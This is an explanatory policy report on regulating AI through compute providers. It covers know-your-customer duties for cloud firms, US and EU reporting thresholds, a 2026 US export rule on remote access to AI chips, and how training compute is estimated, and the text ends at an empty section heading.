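# Enforcing compute reporting and caps through cloud providers and data-centre operators

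## What compute providers are and why regulators act through them

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing power it uses. One branch works through compute providers, the companies that operate AI chips for other firms or for themselves. They include cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, specialist data-centre operators, and technology companies with many AI chips of their own. The law may require a provider to identify its large customers, report very large jobs to an authority, or refuse to supply computing power above a limit. Some of these duties already exist, but many more are only proposals. All of them depend on the provider complying, even when that means losing money or a customer.

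### Training runs, FLOP and clusters

A training run is the computation that produces or further trains an AI model. It uses data to repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Most of this work is multiplication and addition, so engineers measure a run's size by counting these operations. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a FLOP. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, the number of these operations it performs each second.

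A run's total computation is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly what Nvidia's H100 (the leading AI chip of 2023) achieves in practice, performs about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the reporting threshold for developers at 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days.

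The chips also need to sit close together, because they constantly exchange intermediate results during training and slow connections leave them idle. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that large training runs required chips in one physical place with the technology of the time. Methods for spreading a run over several sites loosen that requirement. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one job, and a data centre is the facility that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

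Most developers rent their computing hardware. The provider owns and maintains it, and the customer runs its own software on it remotely. Providers bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a provider can convert chip-hours into total FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. Most of the proposals depend on this conversion.

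### The case for an intermediary

Compute providers give regulators a second source of information about AI developers. If every duty fell on developers, Heim and colleagues argue, they would be reporting on themselves and would have growing incentives to hide the results. One provider often serves several developers, so regulators have fewer companies to deal with, and it can already use its billing records to identify the few customers large enough to matter. It can also check customers' identities and refuse some of them, as an airline does with passengers. Egan and Heim contrast this approach with export controls, since a provider can end remote access at any moment but nobody can recall a chip after its export.

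Compute is easier to control in this way than data or algorithms. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons: tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide, a supplier can withhold them from a particular user, their output is easy to count, and very few companies make or house them.

The same article acknowledges limits to this approach. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, and some specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 2023 US threshold. The counterargument is that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, for as long as adding compute keeps improving models. That seems right for general-purpose models at the frontier, but a compute threshold will still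 miss dangerous small ones. There is also a political risk, since an authority that can see and stop large computations could abuse that power.

### Four roles, and the precedent of the banks

Heim and colleagues divide what a provider can do into four roles. As a *securer*, it protects the customer's model, for instance by preventing theft of the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. As a *record keeper*, it keeps data on who used which chips and for how long. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use this data to trace the company that trained it. Record keeping adds little work because providers already collect much of this data for billing.

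A provider acting as a *verifier* checks information, such as a customer's declaration that a month of heavy use went into several small models, each below the reporting threshold. The provider compares the declaration with the pattern of use and flags any mismatch. A provider acting as an *enforcer* withholds service. It might refuse access to chips until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a planned training run, or close the account of a customer that lacks a required licence.

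Some of these roles are much more feasible than others. Providers already keep records and close accounts. Heim and colleagues thought it likely that providers could use data they already hold to tell a large training run from inference, the running of a finished model for users. They left open how well such methods would work against a customer who tries to defeat them. Providers could not check which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a required safety test, without access to the customer's code or data.

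The precedent for this approach is banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules oblige US financial institutions to identify their customers, establish who owns or controls them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim propose a version for compute, though the banking history they recount is partly a warning. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duty in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion by customers, who split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 daily reporting limit. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime. Compute customers could do something similar by cutting a large project into smaller ones or by posing as several customers.

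Compute oversight has a clear advantage over bank supervision because far fewer companies can host a frontier training run than can hold deposits. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to fall either far below a well-chosen threshold or well above it, which would leave few borderline cases. But bank supervision has a dedicated financial-crime unit in the US Treasury and an international body, the Financial Action Task Force, that sets standards and lists countries that fail to apply safeguards. Egan and Heim found no established equivalent for policing access to compute. Banks can also see the payments they process, whereas cloud providers offer customers confidentiality, and some design their services so that they technically cannot see customers' data.

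### Reporting a customer, reporting a run, capping compute

Discussions of compute oversight often run three duties together, and they demand quite different things of a provider.

To report a customer, a provider needs to know who the customer is and who owns or controls it. The provider can learn most of this when the customer signs the contract. Such a report contains nothing about what the customer computes.

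Reporting a training run requires much more of the provider, which has to recognise that a job is training, add up its compute, and work out whether other jobs or accounts belong to the same run. Chip-hours alone overstate the training compute, because developers also run experiments before and during a project. Egan and Heim put total use at two to four times the compute of the actual training. Heim and colleagues also distinguish record keeping, in which a provider may hold usage data for years and release them only under a warrant, from reporting, in which the law obliges it to disclose the data without being asked.

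To enforce a cap, a provider needs the same knowledge before the customer reaches the limit, and it must be able to stop the job. The total grows as the chips run, so the provider has to monitor it continuously. Egan and Heim propose a scheme in which a threshold triggers identity checks. They suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any customer who reaches it unchecked. The same mechanism could be used for a cap. Egan and Heim also doubt that a customer could cross such a threshold unnoticed, since orders of that size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

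The consequences of failure also differ. An investigator can still use a customer report that arrives three months late, and an authority that learns late of a training run can still examine the model. If a cap fails, the model it was meant to prevent exists. A provider can also comply fully with the duty to report customers, giving the authority the name and owners of every large one, without the authority learning that any of them has trained a model.

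### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimates draw on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

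An authority that supervised those five companies well would cover most of the world's capacity. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the other 29% comes to nearly six million, more than three times what OpenAI was using. That capacity is spread across many owners, which makes it harder to assemble for one training run and also harder to supervise.

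Control is also concentrated by nationality. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an Oxford University count in which American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. These hubs are not always in the company's home country, and the large American providers often build abroad.

The companies that own the chips are frequently not the ones that train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents, a unit that compares chips by peak speed:

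| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta, with some rented capacity |
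| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Its own group's data centres |

The simplest arrangement is an independent provider that rents to a developer. CoreWeave, whose business is renting out AI chips, supplies Meta in roughly this way. The two companies keep separate books, so an auditor can compare what CoreWeave billed with what Meta paid. Oversight may still fail without bad intent. The provider may neglect its checks, or, if a customer rents from several clouds at once, it may see only its own share of that customer's work.

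When a developer owns its data centres, no separate provider keeps records that a regulator could check against the developer's own reports. Google, Meta and SpaceX all train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues argue that such companies should count as providers, so that none of them escapes a duty by labelling its use "internal". That would close the legal gap, but the company would still be reporting on itself.

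A provider that has invested in its customer is harder to classify, and this arrangement is common among frontier developers. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 24% in September 2026, down from about 27% a year earlier (Infobae, *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre*, 2026). Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). Microsoft did not disclose how much of this was payment for cloud services and how much was its share of OpenAI's revenue.

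Anthropic's ties are similar. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing, puts Amazon's investment at about $18 billion and Google's at about $23 billion. Anthropic has in turn committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Provider and customer keep separate records in these cases, but both may profit from the same omission, so agreement between their records is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no financial ties.

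One company can have all of these roles at once. Google trains on its own chips, holds a stake in Anthropic, rents capacity to Meta and rents some itself from SpaceX. Rules therefore have to classify each large job rather than each company. The owner of the building, the owner of the chips, the seller of the service and the user may also be four different companies, so a law that addresses "the provider" has to specify which of them it means. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft obtains some compute from smaller clouds and rents it on to its own customers, and that outside investors co-own some data centres.

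### Three points of failure

A provider can fail in its duties without the customer's involvement. It may skip the checks, avoid learning what it would have to report, or deliberately leave a customer out of its reports. Egan and Heim ask how a regulator would notice, given that the provider understands the technology far better than a new government office does. The customer may be honest, in which case its own filings can reveal what the provider failed to report.

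That comparison cannot expose a run that the provider and customer have agreed to hide, because both will give the same account. A developer with its own data centres can hide a run without such an agreement. In both cases, detection depends on outsiders or on an insider who is willing to talk.

The government of the country hosting the data centre is the remaining weak point. Ordinarily, only its officials can enter the building, seize records or order a shutdown. If it values the investment more than the rule, a breach can go unpunished even when the evidence is good. Other governments can then only apply pressure from outside. The strongest form available to the United States, which Egan and Heim identify, is withholding the next shipment of chips.

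## What the law asks of cloud providers and data-centre operators

Executive Order 14110, the October 2023 order that set the 10^26 FLOP threshold, was the first US measure to require reports on large training runs and on the clusters that could host them. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any run above that size, including planned ones, and share their safety test results. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large cluster had to report its location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP/s in a single data centre, or roughly 100,000 H100s, which at full speed would perform 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. The cluster duty mattered most for providers because it applied even to companies that rent out chips and train no models themselves.

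The order also directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to supply the same reports.

Commerce published two proposals in 2024 to carry this out. The January proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", the industry term for rented computing power. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and the people who own them, and to report a foreign customer's large training run within 15 days. The September proposal would have required developers and cluster owners to file their reports quarterly and to include their plans for the next six months.

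Neither proposal had become a binding rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Commerce then had no instruction to require the run and cluster reports. The identity checks rested on a separate order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which Trump had signed in January 2021, and the revocation did not affect it. Commerce could still have finished that part without new instructions, but the proposal is not binding unless the department issues it as a final rule.

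California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required more of providers than any of these federal texts. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator of the cluster would have had to establish who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's jobs promptly. In Heim and colleagues' terms, the bill would have made the operator a record keeper, a verifier and an enforcer. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

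### The laws now in force bind developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act places the resulting duties on the model's "provider", meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the market, not the cloud company that supplies the compute. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. It must also document how much compute the training used.

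California's second attempt, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and all must report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and also applies to large developers.

| Measure | Duty of a company that only hosts the run | What became of it |
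|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report very large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Not final when the order fell |
| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Report very large clusters every quarter | Not final when the order fell |
| California SB 1047 | Identify customers, assess their purpose, keep records, be able to shut jobs down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
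| EU AI Act | None | Duties for large models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These laws apply to Google because it develops models. They do not require CoreWeave to report a run it hosts for someone else. The regulator therefore learns of a run from its developer, and oversight through providers was supposed to supplement that self-reporting.

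### Closing the rental gap

The only measure in force that binds data-centre operators is an export control, which has a different purpose. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, extended the restriction to chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" based in China or Macau. The rule did not expressly mention renting chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading chip importers, and much of the new capacity served Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the same chips.

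The Bureau announced a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The press release also credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this unusual credit as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

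The rule's formal title is "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" (RIN 0694-AK50). It took effect on 19 November 2026, and public comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule binds companies as soon as it takes effect, but the agency may revise it after reading the comments. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for five named countries, regardless of how the chips will be used.

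### What triggers a licence

American AI chips stay subject to US export law after they leave the country, so the Bureau can attach conditions to what happens to them later. Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

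The companies in question, called "covered companies" below, are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24. In practice the rule is about China.

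Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's capacity. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform at most about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. According to the National Law Review, a customer crosses the threshold with 758 H100s or five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

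The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licensing, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, though the Bureau declined to enforce the rule and has now formally withdrawn it. Executive Order 14110 would have required owners to report a cluster only at around 100 times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 2,300 times the threshold at the end of 2025. A threshold this low makes sense for an export control, which aims to deny an adversary computing capacity at any scale that matters, not just the capacity for frontier training.

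It is unclear whose access counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale says the Bureau counts the access received by companies within the rule's scope, which suggests a single total for all of a data centre's covered customers. Katten advises operators to track compute by customer group and compare each group with the threshold. Many small Chinese customers of one data centre could together trigger the licence requirement on the first reading, but not on Katten's.

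The threshold applies to a single site or across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if their only link is digital. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes the test as whether separate sites operate as a single pooled resource. An operator therefore cannot keep a customer under the threshold by spreading its work across several of the operator's connected sites. However, the test depends on connections between facilities, and as the law firms describe it, it does not clearly count the total computing power one customer rents from unconnected providers.

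**Indirect access.** The rule can apply even when the covered company is not the tenant. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the binding provisions, the Bureau extends the words "for an entity" to a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a covered company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. Read literally, the last of these could include a European start-up that rents 800 H100s, trains a model for its own purposes and then supplies it to a Chinese firm. A data-centre operator could not learn this from its billing records, so it would have to ask the start-up about its business.

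A data-centre operator may need a licence if the use of its chips changes after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers. The supplier reviews the operator's customer checks, finds no covered company and ships without a licence. A year later, the operator wants to rent 800 of the chips to the London subsidiary of a Chinese company. Although the chips have not moved, the Bureau treats the change to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", so the operator needs a licence first. Renting out only 700 chips would have kept it below the threshold.

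The export rule also governs operators' daily business. WilmerHale notes that liability extends to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, the National Law Review points out, because chips installed there have not left the country, so a Chinese company that rents from a site in Virginia does not trigger section 744.24.

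### What suppliers and operators must find out

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction. US export law defines knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, so a supplier cannot defend itself by ignoring obvious signs.

Beyond that general definition, the rule requires the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to give it to the Bureau. Those checks must cover whether persons from a covered country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. A minority shareholder with real influence might not make a customer a covered company, but the supplier would still have to ask about that shareholder. The Bureau says the wider check is meant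 to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

If the data centre cannot or will not provide the information, the supplier faces a "red flag", the export-control term for a warning sign that it must resolve before going ahead. Until then, the Bureau presumes that the supplier has knowledge. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) calls this a layered system because the chip seller has to check how its customer checks its own customers.

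The presumption is probably the best-designed part of the rule. In most reporting regimes, a company that knows less has less to report. Here, a data centre that keeps poor records risks losing its supply of chips, because a careful supplier will not ship to it. But the supplier still depends on what the data centre chooses to show it. The supplier must collect records, but nothing in the law firms' accounts of the rule requires it to check them against actual use, so complete but false records would pass.

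After delivery, most of the burden moves to the operator. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will need authorisation, and that the recipient should follow the Bureau's know-your-customer guidance. According to a summary of the rule in the National Law Review (2026), suppliers should also consider whether their procedures can detect such changes, and should not rely only on checks at the time of sale. Katten suggests contracts that forbid resale to covered companies and give the supplier the right to audit, suspend and terminate. These are a law firm's recommendations, so the amount of monitoring after delivery will depend on the bargaining power of each supplier and operator.

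The Bureau can also act on its own information by using an "is informed" provision to tell a company, individually or by amending the regulations, that specified items need a licence for certain recipients. Once told, the company can no longer claim that it did not know.

Licence applications go through case-by-case review, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. Direct sales to covered companies face a presumption of denial, except for a limited route for lower-performance chips bound for China or Macau. The Bureau revised its review policy for certain chips in January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. On paper, a company therefore has better prospects of getting a licence to rent chips to a Chinese customer than to sell them.

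### Recommender systems and existing services

The one exception to the licence requirement is computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content based on users' behaviour. Online shops and social media feeds use such tools. A system that generates any new text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must file a report naming the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it has made.

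The exclusion covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendation. It therefore depends on what the chips are used for, which is much harder to establish than who is renting them. A cluster that ranks videos during the day could train a language model at night. Distinguishing training from inference would not be enough to confirm exclusive use, because recommender systems need training too. The operator would have to distinguish one kind of training from another, when the customer has a motive to disguise which kind it is running.

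Katten also found a contradiction in the document. The Bureau writes in the preamble that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the binding text exempts them if the report is submitted. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

Data centres that were already providing the restricted access when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after its effective date, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale finds this clause poorly specified because it does not define "significant" computing power or identify the prohibition that a licence would lift. The Bureau appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold by "significant". According to Morrison Foerster, operators who miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", which puts their next shipment of chips at risk.

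### A limit on capacity, with no count of training

Section 744.24 is a compute cap, rather than a requirement to report customers or training runs, and a licence can lift it. It limits the capacity available to a particular group of customers at any one time. It sets no FLOP total and no time limit, so a covered company may use 700 H100s for a week or for three years. The rule does not require anyone to calculate how large a model the company could train in that time.

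Outside the recommender exclusion, the licence requirement in section 744.24 also doesn't depend on whether the customer trains a model. A provider needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Norway to a Chinese retailer that uses them to run a customer-service chatbot. If an American developer with no dealings with covered companies rented 100,000 chips in the same building for the largest training run in history, the rule would produce no report of the run. Using the section as the basis for general oversight of AI training would require adding a way to measure training and extending the rule to other customers.

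Section 744.24 provides for records of who rents from foreign data centres and who owns those tenants, with a penalty for not having them. The Bureau will see these records when it asks for them or when a company applies for a licence. Outside the recommender exclusion, the section does not require operators to report regularly on their customers, although suppliers to American-owned recipients in the five named countries must report their shipments every month.

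### Does the Bureau have this power?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Bureau could legally issue all of this without new legislation. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. The argument for the Bureau depends on the definition of a transfer. Export regulations already treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer, and for decades they have required licences for otherwise ordinary goods destined for uses such as missile or nuclear weapons programmes. On this view, a data centre that begins to serve a covered company puts its chips to a new use, so the Bureau is regulating a transfer of the chips.

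The case against applying the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to rented computing power is that renting it out is a service, and the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau once held this view itself. WilmerHale quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", and cloud companies have widely relied on it. The Bureau also lobbied for a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought it didn't already have that power.

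The objection is stronger against some parts of the rule than others. Asking a supplier to find out what a data centre will do with new chips before shipping them is ordinary export control, and seems likely to survive. Requiring a foreign operator to get a licence for chips it lawfully bought years ago, because it has taken on a new tenant, relies on a much broader idea of a transfer. The 90-day clause is the most vulnerable to the objection because, as WilmerHale points out, it identifies no prohibition. A court may not settle any of this soon, since the 2018 Act exempts the Bureau's rules from most ordinary judicial review. A judge may first consider the question when a company fights an enforcement case.

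### Were earlier services already unlawful?

A second dispute is over what the older control on chips "for an entity", now in section 744.23, already covered. The Bureau maintains in the preamble that it always covered more than deliveries to a Chinese company. As Holland & Knight quote the preamble, the control reaches chips that a third party receives on a covered company's behalf. This includes cases where the covered company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total compute. The Bureau advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

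This claim applies retroactively only to data centres where a covered company bought the chips or used most of the capacity. The National Law Review mocks it as a retroactive ban on renting compute to China, which would be broader. The claim apparently has no minimum size, however, so a covered company that used 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s would fall under the old control but below the new one's threshold.

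The wording gives the Bureau some support. "For" is broader than "to", and the operator of a data centre built to serve a single Chinese tenant could fairly be said to have bought the chips for that tenant. The Bureau had also stated the start date before the November rule. Its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* dated the licence requirement for entities headquartered in the covered countries to 17 November 2023 and confirmed that it still applied.

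The same guidance also helps the companies. It discussed chips exported to or for such entities but did not mention remote users or a 50 per cent test. It also stated that, "until further notice", it did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips. That assurance covered only operators who otherwise complied with the regulations, so it does not settle the matter. But an operator with a large Chinese tenant could reasonably have read it as permission to continue.

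A warning from May 2025 also casts some doubt on the present reading. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Bureau said that supplying chips or services to data centres that train models for companies from China or other embargoed countries raised a red flag, because of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Bureau did not say that a data centre with a majority Chinese tenant needed a licence, although this was the obvious time to say so if it already held that view. The warning is compatible with the present reading, since it would also have covered smaller tenants, but it would have left most readers thinking that commercial renting was allowed.

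The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's statements about past deployments contestable, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney writes that the earlier rules arguably did not prevent remote access. Both firms advise the companies that the rule affects, so their views warrant some scepticism. Even so, the Bureau's claim about the past looks weaker than its claim about the future, because companies can adapt to a broad reading once it is published, but in 2023 they could not have known that the dividing line would be half of a data centre's compute.

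The invitation to self-report may work against oversight, because the operators with the most Chinese business have the most to report and also the strongest reason to wait. A company that comes forward admits a violation under a disputed interpretation, but one that stays silent risks a harsher penalty if the Bureau finds out. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before deciding whether to report.

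### The Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has not passed it, and WilmerHale confirmed in mid-November that it had not become law. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

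The Remote Access Security Act could also become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes and to which members attach measures that have stalled elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but a Senate motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Negotiators were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. It is not yet settled whether the final version will include the Act.

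If the bill passed, it would largely settle whether the Bureau has authority over future rentals. It might also weaken the claim that the Bureau already had authority over past rentals, since a defendant could argue that Congress would not have needed to grant a power the Bureau had held since 2023. The bill concerns access by foreign persons, so it would add no duty to report a domestic developer's training run.

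## How training compute is measured and added up across accounts, companies and sites

The thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws refer to the total computation in a training run. No meter in a data centre shows that total, so someone has to estimate the size of each job, decide which jobs belong to the same run, and add them up. A provider can estimate a single job fairly well from its own records. Calculating the total for a run is harder because its jobs may be split across different accounts, companies or countries.

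### Two estimates of the same run

One way to estimate a run starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip that never has to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful training work. It stays well below 100% because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one that sustains 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) has a utilisation of about 40%.

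The other estimate starts from the model:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that the model learns from. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses this figure for transformers, the design behind most current language models.

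Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, illustrates both formulas. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula based on parameters and tokens converts this to about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula based on chips and time converts it to about 26 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, for instance 16,000 chips running for 69 days.

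The two figures can differ even when everyone reports honestly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they repeat the whole forward calculation, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, while the formula counts six. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use that number instead of the total.

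### What the provider already knows

Providers hold most of the inputs to the hardware estimate but none for the other estimate. The table follows Seferis and Fist, who take the division from Heim and colleagues.

| Information | Who has it today | Use in oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, length of the job | Every provider, for reservations and billing | Sets a ceiling on the operations performed |
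| Traffic between machines, data sent in and out, energy use | Providers, for monitoring equipment | Helps to tell training from other work |
| How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some providers | Gives the utilisation |
| Code, training data, parameters, tokens | The customer | Gives the second estimate |

A provider that has only billing records must assume that the chips ran at peak speed. For a run like Llama's, this gives a ceiling of about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the true figure. The provider can use this ceiling to show that a job stayed below a threshold, but not that it crossed one. The error grows if the provider counts the customer's whole account, because Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times as much compute as the training itself needs. Together, the two effects could make a run look five to ten times its true size.

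The information in the last row of the table is commercially sensitive. A competitor who knew the number of parameters and tokens could work out much of a model's cost and design, and some providers compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic. Special hardware might eventually let a customer prove a fact about its job without revealing anything else. According to Seferis and Fist, Heim and colleagues think the technology exists and would take two to four years to build into AI chips and servers.

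An authority could still compare the two estimates, because the EU AI Act already requires developers to document their training compute. If a developer declares more compute than its provider's ceiling allows, some of the training must have happened elsewhere, and the authority should ask where. If the developer declares far less, the remaining chip-hours went into experiments, serving users, or an undeclared run. The comparison doesn't show which, but an investigator can use it to ask about a specific number of chip-hours.

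### A capacity limit and a run threshold catch different things

The November 2026 remote-access rule avoids this problem by limiting capacity, to 12,000,000 TPP, rather than total compute. According to the National Law Review, TPP counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, as FLOP counts do. Dividing 12,000,000 by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) 16-bit operations per second, of which 3 × 10^17 are useful at an assumed utilisation of 40%. At that rate, a customer exactly at the limit would need about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 10.6 years to reach 10^26.

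Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times if utilisation stayed the same, because the chip performs twice as many of the shorter operations per second. Its TPP does not change.

Three imaginary customers show the difference between the two kinds of limit:

| Customer's use | Capacity | Operations at 40% utilisation | What it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for 18 months | 11 million TPP | 1.3 × 10^25 | The EU threshold only |
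| 5,000 H100s for two weeks | 79 million TPP | 2.4 × 10^24 | The capacity limit only |
| 30,000 H100s for 100 days | 475 million TPP | 1.0 × 10^26 | The capacity limit and both run thresholds |

A data-centre operator can check the capacity limit on the first day of a contract, without knowing what the customer is computing. The limit also roughly caps training compute, as long as the customer wants to finish training quickly. A company that stayed at the limit for 18 months would reach about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh of the American threshold. But if a government applied the limit to everybody, it would cover a great deal of ordinary computing.

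### Structuring and the banks' aggregation rule

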